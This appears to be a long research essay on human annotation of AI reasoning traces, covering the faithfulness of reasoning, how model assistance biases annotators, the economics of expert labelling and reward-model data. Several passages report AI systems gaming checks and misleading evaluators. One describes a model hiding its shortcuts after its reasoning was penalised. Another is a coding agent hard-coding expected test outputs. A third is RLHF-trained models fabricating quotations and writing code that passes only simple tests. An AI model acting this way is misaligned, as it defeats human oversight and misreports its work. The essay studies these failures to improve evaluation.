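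Suppose the model writes that Phelps has won more Olympic medals than anyone else and concludes that he must be the answer. The first statement is true, so an annotator judging validity would object only to the conclusion. But the whole passage is misleading about where the answer came from, because it leaves out the professor's hint. If the model had written "the professor says Phelps, so I'll go with that", it would have given a poor argument but a faithful account of how it reached the answer.

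Under these guidelines, a judge model labels the steps first, and people then mark each label as correct, incorrect or unsure. They can check the labels because the experiment fixes the cause of the model's answer in advance. The organisers keep only cases in which the model followed the hint, so the labels provide little evidence about faithfulness on ordinary problems, where nobody knows what caused the answer.

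Annotators can easily drift between judging whether a trace's reasoning is valid and judging whether it is faithful. For example, an annotator might go from "This step doesn't justify the answer", which is about validity, to "The model guessed and made up the reasons afterwards", which is about faithfulness and can't be checked by reading the trace alone.

### When the label becomes a penalty

The distinction matters when developers train a model on judgments of its reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

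Someone who annotated traces from before and after this training would have found far fewer shortcuts afterwards. Even if every label had been accurate, the comparison would have exaggerated the improvement, because the training had changed what the model disclosed. To find the unmentioned shortcuts, annotators would have to examine what the model did. For example, if a coding agent writes the expected test results directly into its program, annotators can see this in the code even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

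Penalising invalid steps can teach a model to leave them out of its writing. This is less of a risk when the written solution is the final product, such as a proof, because an annotator can mark the missing step as an error. A private reasoning trace doesn't have to be complete, so an annotator has no grounds for marking an omission.

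## What help from models does to annotators

A difficult proof can take an expert half an hour or more to check, so organisers often have a model read it too. The annotator may then get quotations to check a claim against, a list of possible flaws, a full analysis with the conclusion removed, arguments for both verdicts, or a proposed verdict to confirm. An annotator given a list of possible flaws still has to decide whether each one is real, but one given a proposed verdict can accept it without reading the proof.

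Any kind of help from a model can make labels better or worse. If the model flags a division by zero that the annotator had missed, the annotator can correct the label. But the annotator may also mark a sound step wrong out of deference because the model flagged it. In both cases the annotator ends up agreeing with the model, so counting agreements doesn't show whether the help improved the label.

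Suppose the help is right on a share m of items, where it raises accuracy by g, and wrong on the rest, where it lowers accuracy by l. The overall change is

mg − (1 − m)l.

Suppose a model's help raises annotators' accuracy by 15 points when the model is right and lowers it by 20 when the model is wrong. Help from a model that is right half the time then lowers average accuracy by 2.5 points, while help from one that is right 95% of the time raises it by about 13. Deferring to a strong model can thus make labels more accurate on average, but a larger share of the remaining errors are then the model's own, which is a problem if the labels are meant to test that model or a similar one.

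### Critiques of summaries and code

In an early experiment at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues asked labellers to write as many criticisms of a short summary as they could (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). Some labellers also saw eight criticisms written by a model and could insert any of them with a click. These labellers produced about 50% more criticisms in roughly the same time, and edited only 15% of the ones they inserted.

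To find out whether the extra criticisms were real, Saunders and colleagues used summaries in which the writers had planted a subtle flaw. Labellers found the flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers judged about the same share of criticisms valid, 71% with help and 73% without. Because labellers made more criticisms with help, these figures imply that the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. That is tolerable when someone will review the criticisms later, but under a first-error protocol a single false objection causes a sound solution to be labelled as flawed.

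*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) studied paid reviewers of code, who had a median of five years' experience in Python and took about 50 minutes per example. Aided reviewers started from a critique written by a model. They often deleted some of its comments but less often added their own. Their reviews were more comprehensive than those of unaided reviewers, but no more comprehensive than the model's own. Aided reviewers reported invented bugs and trivial complaints less often than the model did, but more often than unaided reviewers.

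The same study shows how hard it is to separate the two effects without planted errors. McAleese and colleagues ran their critic on ChatGPT training data that a first annotator had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second annotator reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second annotators rated "flawless" answers similarly poorly only 6% of the time. Part of the gap must come from selection, since the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. The rest could come from real errors or from deference to the critic, and there were no independent labels to distinguish the two.

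### When the model is wrong

More recent experiments look separately at the items the model gets wrong. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people at home check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. A model that searched the web was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. But on the 280 sentences it was least confident about, it was right 60.5% of the time, less often than a majority vote of the raters. Jain and colleagues then gave nine groups different parts of the model's output for these sentences and compared them with a group that had no help. The groups averaged 72 people. The table shows how accuracy changed in six of them.

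| What raters saw | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | better | no clear change |
| Verdict alone | better | no clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | better | worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | better | worse |
| Two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | no clear change | no clear change |

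Quoted evidence raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the model was right and left it about the same when the model was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5% without help). Adding the model's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the model was right, but raters also adopted its mistakes, even though they had read several warnings that the output could be misleading. Overall accuracy did not clearly improve. The opposing arguments neither helped nor harmed, perhaps because raters ignored them.

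The benefit also depended on how good the raters were. In a later round, when the same pool had more practice, unaided raters were right on 82.7% of all sentences, and evidence no longer helped raters measurably. Showing the model's full output with its verdict and confidence reduced the odds of a correct rating by about 27%, enough to lower a rater's accuracy from 75% to 69%.

These raters were not experts, and the model was unusually unreliable on those sentences. Checking a proof is also different because an annotator can often test an objection using the text itself. If a model flags that step 6 divides by zero when x = 2, the annotator can substitute 2 and check. Such an objection is more like quoted evidence than a verdict, which is a reason to expect it to do less harm.

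Answering a question before consulting a model does not stop people from deferring to it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), who also produced FindTheFlaws, gave 192 non-experts four questions each on law, medicine and Lojban. Participants chose between two answers and stated their confidence, then questioned an older GPT model for as long as they liked and answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but copying the model's initial answers would have given 75%.

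On average, the conversation multiplied the odds participants gave to the model's answer by about 4.5 when that answer was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. Half the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. They moved less towards the model's preferred answer than the other participants did and were more accurate when that answer was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher.

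### Experts and planted errors

Experts can resist a wrong suggestion without noticing that it is wrong. In a test of *EduPanel* (2026), an automatic judge of teaching videos, experts gave their own ratings and also assessed the judge's output, which contained deliberately planted errors. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. They caught 51% of the false positives and 40% of the false negatives. If the same holds for reasoning, annotators would notice a flaw that a model wrongly reports more easily than one it misses.

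The planted errors nevertheless had little effect on the experts' own ratings. Where the judge's output contained a planted error, the experts revised 21% of their 312 ratings, and 17% of those revisions, or about 11 ratings, followed the error. Where the output was correct, they revised 17% of 960 ratings, nearly always for the better. The experts may have been protected because they had already formed a view, but the test had no group that saw the judge's output first.

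Correcting a suggestion also takes more work than accepting it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators reviewed labels that a model had already filled in, and they showed a weak tendency to save effort by reporting fewer of the model's errors. Annotators with a favourable attitude to AI left more errors uncorrected. Sceptics were more accurate overall, though they changed more labels that had been right. More than half of the annotators skipped the attitude survey, and this group behaved like those who favoured AI. Organisers could reduce the incentive to accept suggestions by asking for a written reason whether the annotator accepts or rejects one.

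### The Open Proof Corpus's issue summaries

People who grade proofs now often have help from a model. For ProofBench, Ma and colleagues gave experts an optional AI-generated judgment alongside the reference solution and marking scheme. Two experts who both consulted it would give closer marks than two unaided experts. An automatic grader built on a similar model might also look better than it is.

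Dekoninck and colleagues were more cautious with the Open Proof Corpus. After several hundred proofs, they began showing judges a list of possible issues written by OpenAI's o4-mini, which was told not to give a verdict. The judges reported that the lists made them faster and better at detecting errors. To check for bias, the researchers also had o4-mini judge proofs and compared how often it agreed with the human judges before and after the change. They found no significant difference and concluded that the lists had introduced no bias.

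This is weak evidence, because changes in agreement are a poor guide to changes in accuracy. Suppose the list alerts judges to real flaws they would have missed in four of every 100 proofs. If o4-mini also rejects those proofs, agreement with it rises by four points. But if the list leads judges to wrongly reject four sound proofs that o4-mini also rejects, agreement rises by the same amount while accuracy falls by four points. Some rise in agreement would still be expected if the lists helped as much as the judges reported, so it is slightly puzzling that there was none.

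Other changes could have hidden a rise in agreement. The organisers adjusted the mix of problems every day, adding harder ones when models did well, and replaced one of the models writing proofs partway through. Harder proofs would tend to lower agreement, which could cancel any increase from the lists. The comparison was also imprecise. If 400 proofs came before the change and agreement was around 85%, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.6 points.

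A randomised test would have cost little extra. About 400 proofs went to two judges after the pilot. The organisers could have shown the list to one of the two, chosen at random, and asked a third person who had not seen it to settle the disagreements. Because the two judges would have read the same proof, its difficulty could not explain a difference between them. The useful results would be three separate rates:

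- how often judges catch a real flaw that the list mentions;
- how often they catch a real flaw that it omits;
- how often they reject a sound proof to which it objects.

The second rate could fall even if the first rises, because a judge who has checked five listed issues may feel finished. Some proofs that both judges agreed on would also need a careful third reading.

Dekoninck and colleagues withheld the lists when judges graded the experiments in which a model had selected the best of several proofs, so that the same kind of model could not influence both the selection and the grade.

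### Reasoning with the label removed

Organisers can also show annotators the model's whole analysis but hide its conclusion. *ReasonScaffold* (Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava, 2026) tested this on 500 remarks from conversations. Four annotators per task judged either whether each remark was positive, negative or neutral, or whether it expressed an opinion. They did not know there would be a second round, in which they saw a model's reasoning without its label and could revise their own labels.

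Average kappa rose from 0.76 to 0.98 for sentiment and from 0.73 to 0.85 for opinions. Annotators revised only 0.74% of their sentiment labels and 1.05% of their opinion labels. Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava suggest that the reasoning settled a few ambiguous cases without causing widespread changes.

The numbers imply that very few cases were involved. If two annotators each revise 0.74% of their labels, they can remove disagreement on at most 1.5% of remarks. A rise of 0.22 in kappa means that disagreement fell by 0.22 times the level expected by chance. Therefore

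0.22 × (1 − pₑ) ≤ 0.015,

and chance agreement pₑ must have been at least 93%. This is possible only if about 96% or more of the remarks got the same label. The jump in kappa would then come from about seven remarks per pair of annotators.

Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava did not measure whether the revised labels were more accurate, and for sentiment there may be no single right answer. Two annotators who read the same analysis can come to agree because they both notice something they had overlooked, or because they both accept the same mistake. Removing the label may not hide much, since an analysis that calls step 4 of a proof "unjustified" already reveals the verdict. The three-stage procedure is still useful for proofs, where an expert panel could check each revision against the mathematics.

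### Wrong answers that look right

Annotators' approval can also shape the model they judge. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, usually through a reward model that predicts their ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this training makes wrong answers harder to detect. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories or to write programs. Thirty-five readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

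The training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but readers accepted wrong answers about the stories more often afterwards. The rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The trained model had learned to invent or select supporting quotations. For programs, the students' verdicts were wrong 45.7% of the time, up from 31.3%. Students typically tried two or three simple tests per program, and the model had learned to write code that passed such tests but failed harder ones.

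A later replication casts doubt on the cause. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not see the story at all, so it could only judge how plausible an argument sounded. The model being trained therefore had little chance to learn the right answers.

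When Chandna and colleagues restored the stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. Wen and colleagues told Chandna's group that the limited information was intentional. The replication covered one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people.

So the original study is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. Its measurements of human readers are less affected, because those readers did accept more wrong answers after a model learned to sound convincing, whatever caused it to learn that. Models that help annotators carry the same risk if developers train them on annotators' ratings of how helpful a critique seems. McAleese and colleagues reduced this risk by having reviewers insert a bug into the code before rating critiques of it. Because the reviewers knew where the bug was, they were unlikely to reward a critique that missed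 it, even a convincing one.

### Help that nobody declared

Paid annotators can also use help that the organisers didn't provide, such as by pasting a proof into a chatbot and submitting its verdict. Hard work and per-item pay make this tempting. One participant in the study by Recchia and colleagues admitted to consulting an outside source against the rules, but admissions are a poor measure of how common this is.

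Undeclared use of a model can raise agreement between annotators while lowering their accuracy. If two annotators are each right 90% of the time, independently, on yes-or-no questions, they agree on 82% of items. If both then secretly copy the same model on the same half of the items, and the model is right on 80% of that half, their accuracy falls to 85% but their agreement rises to 91%. An organiser who monitors only agreement would conclude that quality had improved.

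If the model is better than the annotators, copying it makes their labels more accurate. The labels are still unsuitable as a human standard for testing automatic judges, because a judge's score against them partly measures how closely the judge resembles the model. Buying a second label from another annotator doesn't help if that person uses the same model.

Ordinary gold questions don't reliably detect annotators who secretly copy a model's answers, since a strong model will answer most of them correctly. Organisers need to include some questions to which popular models are known to give the same wrong label. An annotator who repeatedly gives those wrong labels is probably copying. Requiring written reasons does little to prevent this, because a chatbot can write those too. Allowing models openly for part of the work and recording what the annotator saw may work better, because annotators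 then have less reason to hide their use of models.

### Which should come first

The evidence favours having annotators judge before they see the help, but support for this order as a way to make labels more accurate is modest. Earlier studies reviewed by Jain and colleagues found that requiring an initial decision can reduce over-reliance. The EduPanel experts rarely followed planted errors after rating for themselves, but Recchia and colleagues' participants answered first and still deferred. None of these experiments randomly assigned experts to the two orders or tested the order on written proofs.

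A stronger argument for having annotators judge before they see a model's help is that, as with reference solutions, it leaves a record of which labels the help changed. Organisers can then use gold questions to measure how many of those changes were improvements. This argument holds whether or not judging first makes the labels more accurate. If annotators see the help first, organisers can't learn how they would have judged alone.

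The kind of help annotators see probably matters at least as much as when they see it. Showing them evidence or specific objections they can check seems safer than showing them a verdict with a confidence score, though the best comparison of the two comes from fact-checking by non-experts.

Having annotators judge each solution before they see the model's help loses most of the time the help could save, because they still have to read the whole solution unaided. This is worth the extra time for labels that will test automatic judges. For training data, organisers could show the help from the start but withhold it on a random tenth of the solutions, to measure how much it changes the labels.

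## What a usable label costs

Most of the price of a label is reading time. The hourly rate alone does not determine it, because several people may judge the same solution and the organisers may then throw it away. A rough formula is

cost per usable label = (hours per judgment × hourly rate × judgments per item ÷ share of items kept) + overhead,

where overhead is the cost of recruitment, training and management, spread over the usable labels. Suppose an expert who earns $90 an hour needs 20 minutes to find the first error in a solution. One judgment costs $30. If three experts read every solution and the organisers keep 75% of them, a usable label costs $30 × 3 ÷ 0.75 = $120 before overhead.

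### The hours behind Hard2Verify

Pandit and colleagues published unusually complete figures for Hard2Verify. Their 52 annotators came through Turing, a company that supplies experts, and 35 of them had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. A solution took 90 minutes to grade and 63 to review on average, and the longest took up to four hours. For 200 solutions, that makes

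200 × (90 + 63) / 60 = 510 hours,

or about 2.5 hours per solution and 16 minutes for each of the 1,860 steps. At an illustrative $100 an hour, a solution costs $255 and a step $27.

Each solution went through three rounds of review, and the 63 minutes could be the time for all three rounds together or for each one. The first reading fits the stated total of "over 500 hours". If each round took 63 minutes, the total would be 930 hours and a solution would cost $465.

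At Hard2Verify's pace of 16 minutes per step, the 800,000 labels in PRM800K would have taken about 219,000 hours and cost $22 million. The real cost was probably far lower. At the limit of about 30 seconds per step that Lightman and colleagues suggested, the same labels would take 6,700 hours and cost $670,000. Hard2Verify had harder problems and required much more checking per step. A budget for step labels can therefore be wrong by a factor of about 30 if it uses the time per step from a project with different problems or checking requirements.

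### Discards and overhead

Disagreement between annotators raises the cost of a usable label. The finished ProcessBench dataset has one label per solution, but the solutions it kept needed about 3.5 judgments each. ProcessBench also discarded three solutions for every seven it kept. If each discarded solution took five judgments, the discards add about 2.1 judgments per kept solution, for a total of about 5.6 per usable label. At $30 per judgment, that is about $170.

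Recruitment also costs more than one would estimate from the number of annotators, because organisers have to test candidates who fail and may later drop annotators and discard their labels, as happened in the DeepMind study.

Many AI developers leave this work to companies such as Mercor, which recruits professionals and sells their work as training data. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. A developer therefore pays roughly $150 for an hour that earns the expert $100. At that markup, annotating a Hard2Verify solution costs $383 and a step $41, not counting the developer's own staff, who still write guidelines and check samples.

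The markup may grow. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, was 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and the company expects it to reach 56% by 2030. At that margin, if contractors' pay were Mercor's only direct cost, a customer would pay $227 for an hour of work that earns the expert $100. But part of the expected rise in margin comes from a change in what Mercor sells, so the markup on plain annotation may rise less.

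### Advertised pay

*The AI Training Rate Card* from AITraining.jobs collects open AI training roles from the platforms' own job boards. On 4 December 2026, it included 3,988 roles with a stated hourly rate. The table shows the platforms with the highest and lowest median rates in four fields.

| Field | Highest median | Lowest median |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
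| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

For mathematics and science roles open to US residents, the median advertised pay was $90, with $37 at Invisible and $114 at AfterQuery. Pay varies partly because platforms hire in different countries. But even among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertised more than four times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work.

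Specialists can earn more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, lists advertised hourly rates of up to $400 for civil rights attorneys, $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers.

These are advertised rates, which may be the top of a range and do not account for unpaid hours spent on applications or waiting for work. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 each. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on these workers, gives 30,000 as the number who work on the platform in a week. If the 30,000 is a weekly count, the average contractor earns around $930 a week, or about nine hours' pay at $100 an hour. Most of them must work part-time, earn much less than the advertised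 rates, or both.

In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), counts more than five million experts in the company's network. If 30,000 of them work in a given week, more than 99% of the network is idle that week, and nobody outside the company knows how many of the idle experts could judge a proof.

### Data spending and computing

Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. In November, a funding round valued the company at $20 billion. The valuation of AfterQuery, a younger competitor, rose even faster, from $300 million in April to a reported $3.2 billion in September, according to 钛媒体's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷*.

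Nobody has good statistics for the whole market. *Feeding the machine*, a feature from late 2025, cites rough estimates from investors and insiders that AI labs would spend over $10 billion on data that year, most of it from about five companies. In Cognitive Revolution's *The Data Factory*, Manu Sharma, who runs the data company Labelbox, says every leading Western lab spends more than $1 billion a year. He sells such data and would benefit from a high estimate, but the two figures are compatible.

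Only a small part of this money can be going to people who mark errors in reasoning. Much of it pays for example answers, grading criteria and simulated software in which agents practise. Chinese developers also buy recordings of people at work. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for a record of a user's behaviour and about 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a work task. A fully reviewed olympiad solution costs about as much as one of the cheaper recordings.

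Whether human data costs more than computing depends on which computing is counted. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang compared the total 2024 revenue of major data-labelling companies with the reported cost of training six leading models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The revenue was about 3.1 times the training cost. But the revenue came from all of the companies' customers, while the training cost covered only the final runs of those six models.

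Final runs are also a small part of what developers spend on computing. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, about $500 million of it on final runs. If the same ratio held for the other developers, the data would have cost 0.31 times as much as all their research and development computing, compared with 3.1 times as much as the final runs alone.

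Zhu and Kang assume a price of $100 per annotation in their two case studies. SkyRL-SQL, a model for database queries, needed $360 of computing and 600 annotations, so the data would cost 167 times as much as the computing. For MiniMax-M1, the data would cost $14 million, against $500,000 of computing, if people had labelled all 140,000 training samples. As Zhu and Kang point out, the data would still cost more than the computing at a tenth of the assumed price, but both cases again leave out the experiments that came before the final run.

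The cost of checking some reasoning carefully is negligible for a large developer. At $383 per solution, reproducing all of Hard2Verify's annotation would cost about $77,000. By comparison, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, according to figures that Epoch AI takes from The Information.

### Cancelled projects and hurried work

A feature by 凤凰网 describes a worker called Katya, who joined a Mercor project on which several hundred people wrote questions, ideal answers and grading criteria. Each task took hours. The project paused two days after she started, and a manager cancelled it a few days later. She received another offer on a Sunday evening, with an introductory meeting 45 minutes after signing. She accepted because she had just lost one job without warning, and she worked until she had to sleep.

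Insecure work affects the cost of labels as well as the people who produce them. Suppose an annotator is paid $100 an hour for eight hours of training. If she grades 100 solutions, the training adds $8 to the cost of each. If the project closes after she has graded ten, it adds $80. The organisers also lose what she has learned about borderline cases, which is hard to write down in a guideline. The effect on accuracy is less certain, but an annotator who expects the work to be gone tomorrow has a reason to keep going when tired, and subtle errors are easy to miss in that state.

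Paying by the piece gives annotators a more direct incentive to hurry. Sun and colleagues paid LSR-Ben's annotators by the question. If a project pays $60 per solution, an annotator who reads for 90 minutes earns $40 an hour, while one who skims for 30 minutes earns $120. Hourly pay removes this incentive but gives annotators a reason to work slowly. Organisers therefore need to watch their budget if they pay by the hour, and need more gold questions if they pay by the piece.

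An annotator can also save time by asking a chatbot. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reports that several contractors who reviewed ChatGPT prompts lost their jobs for using AI tools, and that agencies managing more than 10,000 contractors audit them for such shortcuts. The audits add overhead, and after a dismissal someone still has to decide what to do with the labels the person already delivered.

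Buyers sometimes discover bad data only after paying for it. According to 虎嗅网, model developers have begun to measure whether a purchased dataset improves a model, and have blacklisted suppliers whose data was very poor. The same article reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, after finding serious problems in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it checked. If a buyer had to discard that share of a dataset, each usable item would cost about 2.5 times the agreed price per item.

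### The argument that people cannot keep pace

Suppose experts have H hours for checking, models write N solutions that matter, and each takes t hours to check. The share that experts can check is

H / (N × t).

The case against human annotation is that the amount of AI reasoning to check (N) grows faster than the expert hours available (H), that the time per check (t) rises as reasoning gets harder, and that fewer people remain qualified to do the checking, which limits H. If all of this is true, the share of reasoning that experts can check shrinks towards zero however much developers spend.

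Spending on expert labor and spending on computing appear to be growing at fairly similar rates. Mercor's annualized revenue in June 2026 was $2 billion, more than three times its 2025 revenue. Anthropic's spending on computing grows about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If expert hours tripled every year and output quadrupled, the share of output that experts could check would fall by a quarter each year and by about three quarters over five years. The actual decline is probably steeper, since a dollar of computing buys more output every year, and one fast-growing company's revenue is weak evidence of the total supply of expert hours.

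Experts are too slow and expensive to read every attempt a model makes in training. If a model made eight attempts at each of MiniMax-M1's 140,000 training samples, reading them at Hard2Verify's pace would take experts 2.9 million hours and cost about $286 million, whereas the computing for the training cost $500,000. Pandit and colleagues assume that human experts cannot audit every attempt, and give this as a reason to build automatic verifiers.

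### Most output needs no reader

Nobody needs to read most of those attempts. A program can check many final answers, and experts can estimate how often a model reasons badly by reading a random sample, whose size hardly depends on how much the model writes. The number of solutions experts need to read can therefore grow much more slowly than the number the model produces.

Checking a sample doesn't help someone who wants to rely on a particular result. If 5% of a model's proofs are wrong, a mathematician who builds on one of them needs to know whether it is among the 5%. OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October raised this problem on a large scale. The main obstacle to checking them would have been finding two or three suitable referees for each paper, not the cost. First Proof's 30 referees spent two days on 39 solutions, or about 1.5 referee-days per solution. At that pace,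 the 722 papers would take about 1,100 referee-days, or $1.5 million for eight-hour days at the $170 an hour advertised for physicists. Long papers might take several times as much work, but the cost would still be small for OpenAI.

### Does checking take longer?

There is fairly good evidence that harder reasoning takes longer to check. Shao and colleagues observed this while annotating proofs. The gap between 30 seconds and 16 minutes per step also supports it, although differences in protocol explain part of that gap.

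Checking also takes longer as models improve, even if the problems stay the same. An annotator looking for the first error can stop at step 4 if step 4 is wrong, but has to read a correct ten-step solution to the end. As errors become rarer, each flawed solution also costs more to find. The scores that Pandit and colleagues report imply that 158 of Hard2Verify's 200 solutions contained an error, so at $255 per solution, each flawed solution cost about $323 to find. At the same price per solution, if one in 100 were flawed, each would cost $25,500 to find.

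Better-written solutions could take less time to annotate. The annotator wouldn't have to look up a cited theorem if the proof gave its exact statement and page, or work out whether a second case really is "similar" to the first if the proof wrote it out. But a solution with more steps isn't necessarily easier to check. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the most steps of the three models in Hard2Verify and got the smallest share of them right. GTBench's graders also struggled to find the main argument in long answers.

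I expect clearer writing to help most with routine steps, which already take little judgment. Larger savings are possible when a program does the checking, as Lean does for formal mathematical proofs, but medicine and law have no such program.

### Can higher pay find more experts?

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* considers the objection that improving training data relies on human experts, and that this will stop working once AI is smarter than they are. It argues that such bottlenecks will slow AI progress but not prevent it. But a developer that makes progress with less human data could still lack people who can tell whether a model's reasoning is sound.

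Some people can still check a model's work after it surpasses them at solving problems, because people can sometimes find a mistake in a solution they could not have written. But the pool of qualified people shrinks as the subject gets narrower. Thousands of people can check an olympiad solution, while perhaps a few dozen can check a research proof about matroids, and those few are busy with their own research.

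Higher pay attracts people to annotation in general. PYMNTS reports that data annotator ranks fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing US jobs, and that experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for online data work. Pay can also persuade busy specialists to work more hours. If 40 people in the world can check a certain kind of proof, going from two hours a week each to ten raises the total from 80 hours to 400, enough to check 160 solutions at 2.5 hours each. Beyond that, more money mostly raises the price of the same work, because a new specialist takes years to train.

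Developers will also have to compete for these hours. Mercor expects foundation model companies to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, as banks and other businesses hire experts to test their own agents. willdepue forecasts in *A Stargate for Data* that spending on data will exceed $100 billion a year by then. At $150 an hour, $100 billion would pay for about 330,000 full-time experts, but part of the money would go on private datasets, and most of the experts would be lawyers, programmers and doctors rather than the few dozen people who can check the proof about matroids.

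## How far a limited number of human labels can go

Developers who can't buy more expert hours can still choose which solutions the experts read. This choice matters because many labels barely improve a reward model. For example, if the model already gives an absurd step a score near zero, an expert who labels that step as incorrect only confirms the score.

### Showing people the convincing mistakes

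For most of PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues showed labellers solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that reached a wrong final answer. The reward model must have misjudged at least one step in each, except in a few cases where the answer-checking program had marked a correct answer as wrong.

Measuring the benefit with people would have meant paying for a second large dataset, so they ran a simulation with a model as the labeller:

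1. A small reward model learned from one solution per problem, then scored 1,000 solutions per problem.
2. For each problem, the researchers picked the solutions with the highest scores, making sure that at least four fifths of them had wrong answers.
3. The large reward model trained on PRM800K labelled these solutions in place of people.
4. New small reward models learned from the labels, and the researchers compared them with models that had learned from randomly chosen solutions.

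The slopes of the two trend lines suggest that selection made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient. The gain per hour may be smaller than this gain per label, because a person, unlike a model, probably takes longer to label a convincing solution than a clumsy one. If convincing solutions took experts twice as long, a 2.6-fold gain per label would shrink to a 1.3-fold gain per hour.

The simulation also differs from OpenAI's collection of human labels, during which Lightman and colleagues retrained the reward model between rounds. When they tried retraining in the simulation, training became unstable for reasons they couldn't diagnose, and the resulting models were no better than those produced using a single selector.

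Selection makes the dataset unrepresentative of the model's ordinary output. Only 13% of the solutions in phase 2 end correctly, but this figure doesn't measure how often the model solved problems. Lightman and colleagues considered the dataset too skewed to train an outcome reward model on it alone. It must also contain few examples of faulty reasoning that leads to a right answer, since the rule selects solutions with wrong answers.

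Organisers can correct for selection if they know each solution's chance of reaching an annotator. Suppose a model has written 10,000 solutions and an automatic judge flags 500 of them. Experts read 200 flagged solutions and find errors in 120, then read 200 of the other 9,500 and find errors in 4. The raw error rate is 124 in 400, or 31%. Scaling each group back to its true size gives

500 × 0.60 + 9,500 × 0.02 = 490,

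or 4.9% of all solutions. The second term depends on only four errors, so the true number of faulty solutions in the unflagged group could be anywhere from about 50 to 480. For PRM800K, even this correction is impossible, because solutions that the reward model ranked low had almost no chance of reaching a labeller.

### Labels from continuations

Monte Carlo labelling, the method used in Math-Shepherd, needs no annotators. It scores each step by the share of a model's continuations from that step that reach the known answer.

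Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, used eight continuations per step for Alibaba's Qwen models, so a ten-step solution needs 80. As labels, they tried both the score itself and a yes-or-no version that counts a step as correct if at least one continuation succeeds. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) explains that OmegaPRM needs fewer continuations because it finds the first error by binary search. If continuations from step 5 succeed, the search moves to later steps, and otherwise to earlier ones. Ten steps then need at most four tests, or 32 continuations.

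A high score doesn't make a step correct, and a low one doesn't make it wrong. Take the notebook solution from an earlier section, where step 2 gives 14 × 3 as 45. Suppose the model notices the slip and repairs it in one continuation out of five. The chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is

1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 83%,

so the faulty step will probably get a good label. Now suppose a correct step opens a problem so hard that the model finishes it only 5% of the time. All eight continuations fail with probability 0.95⁸ ≈ 66%, and the correct step will probably get a bad label.

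Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, compared Monte Carlo labels with the human first-error labels in ProcessBench and found that some placed the error too early and others too late. The early labels came mostly from problems that the model writing the continuations could rarely solve, while the late ones appeared when that model repaired the first error but not the ones that followed. To correct for the model's ability, Ding and colleagues divide a step's score by the share of the model's attempts from scratch that succeed, and cap the result at 1. If a model solves a problem in 40% of attempts from scratch and succeeds in 30% of continuations from step 3, the corrected score for that step is 0.75.

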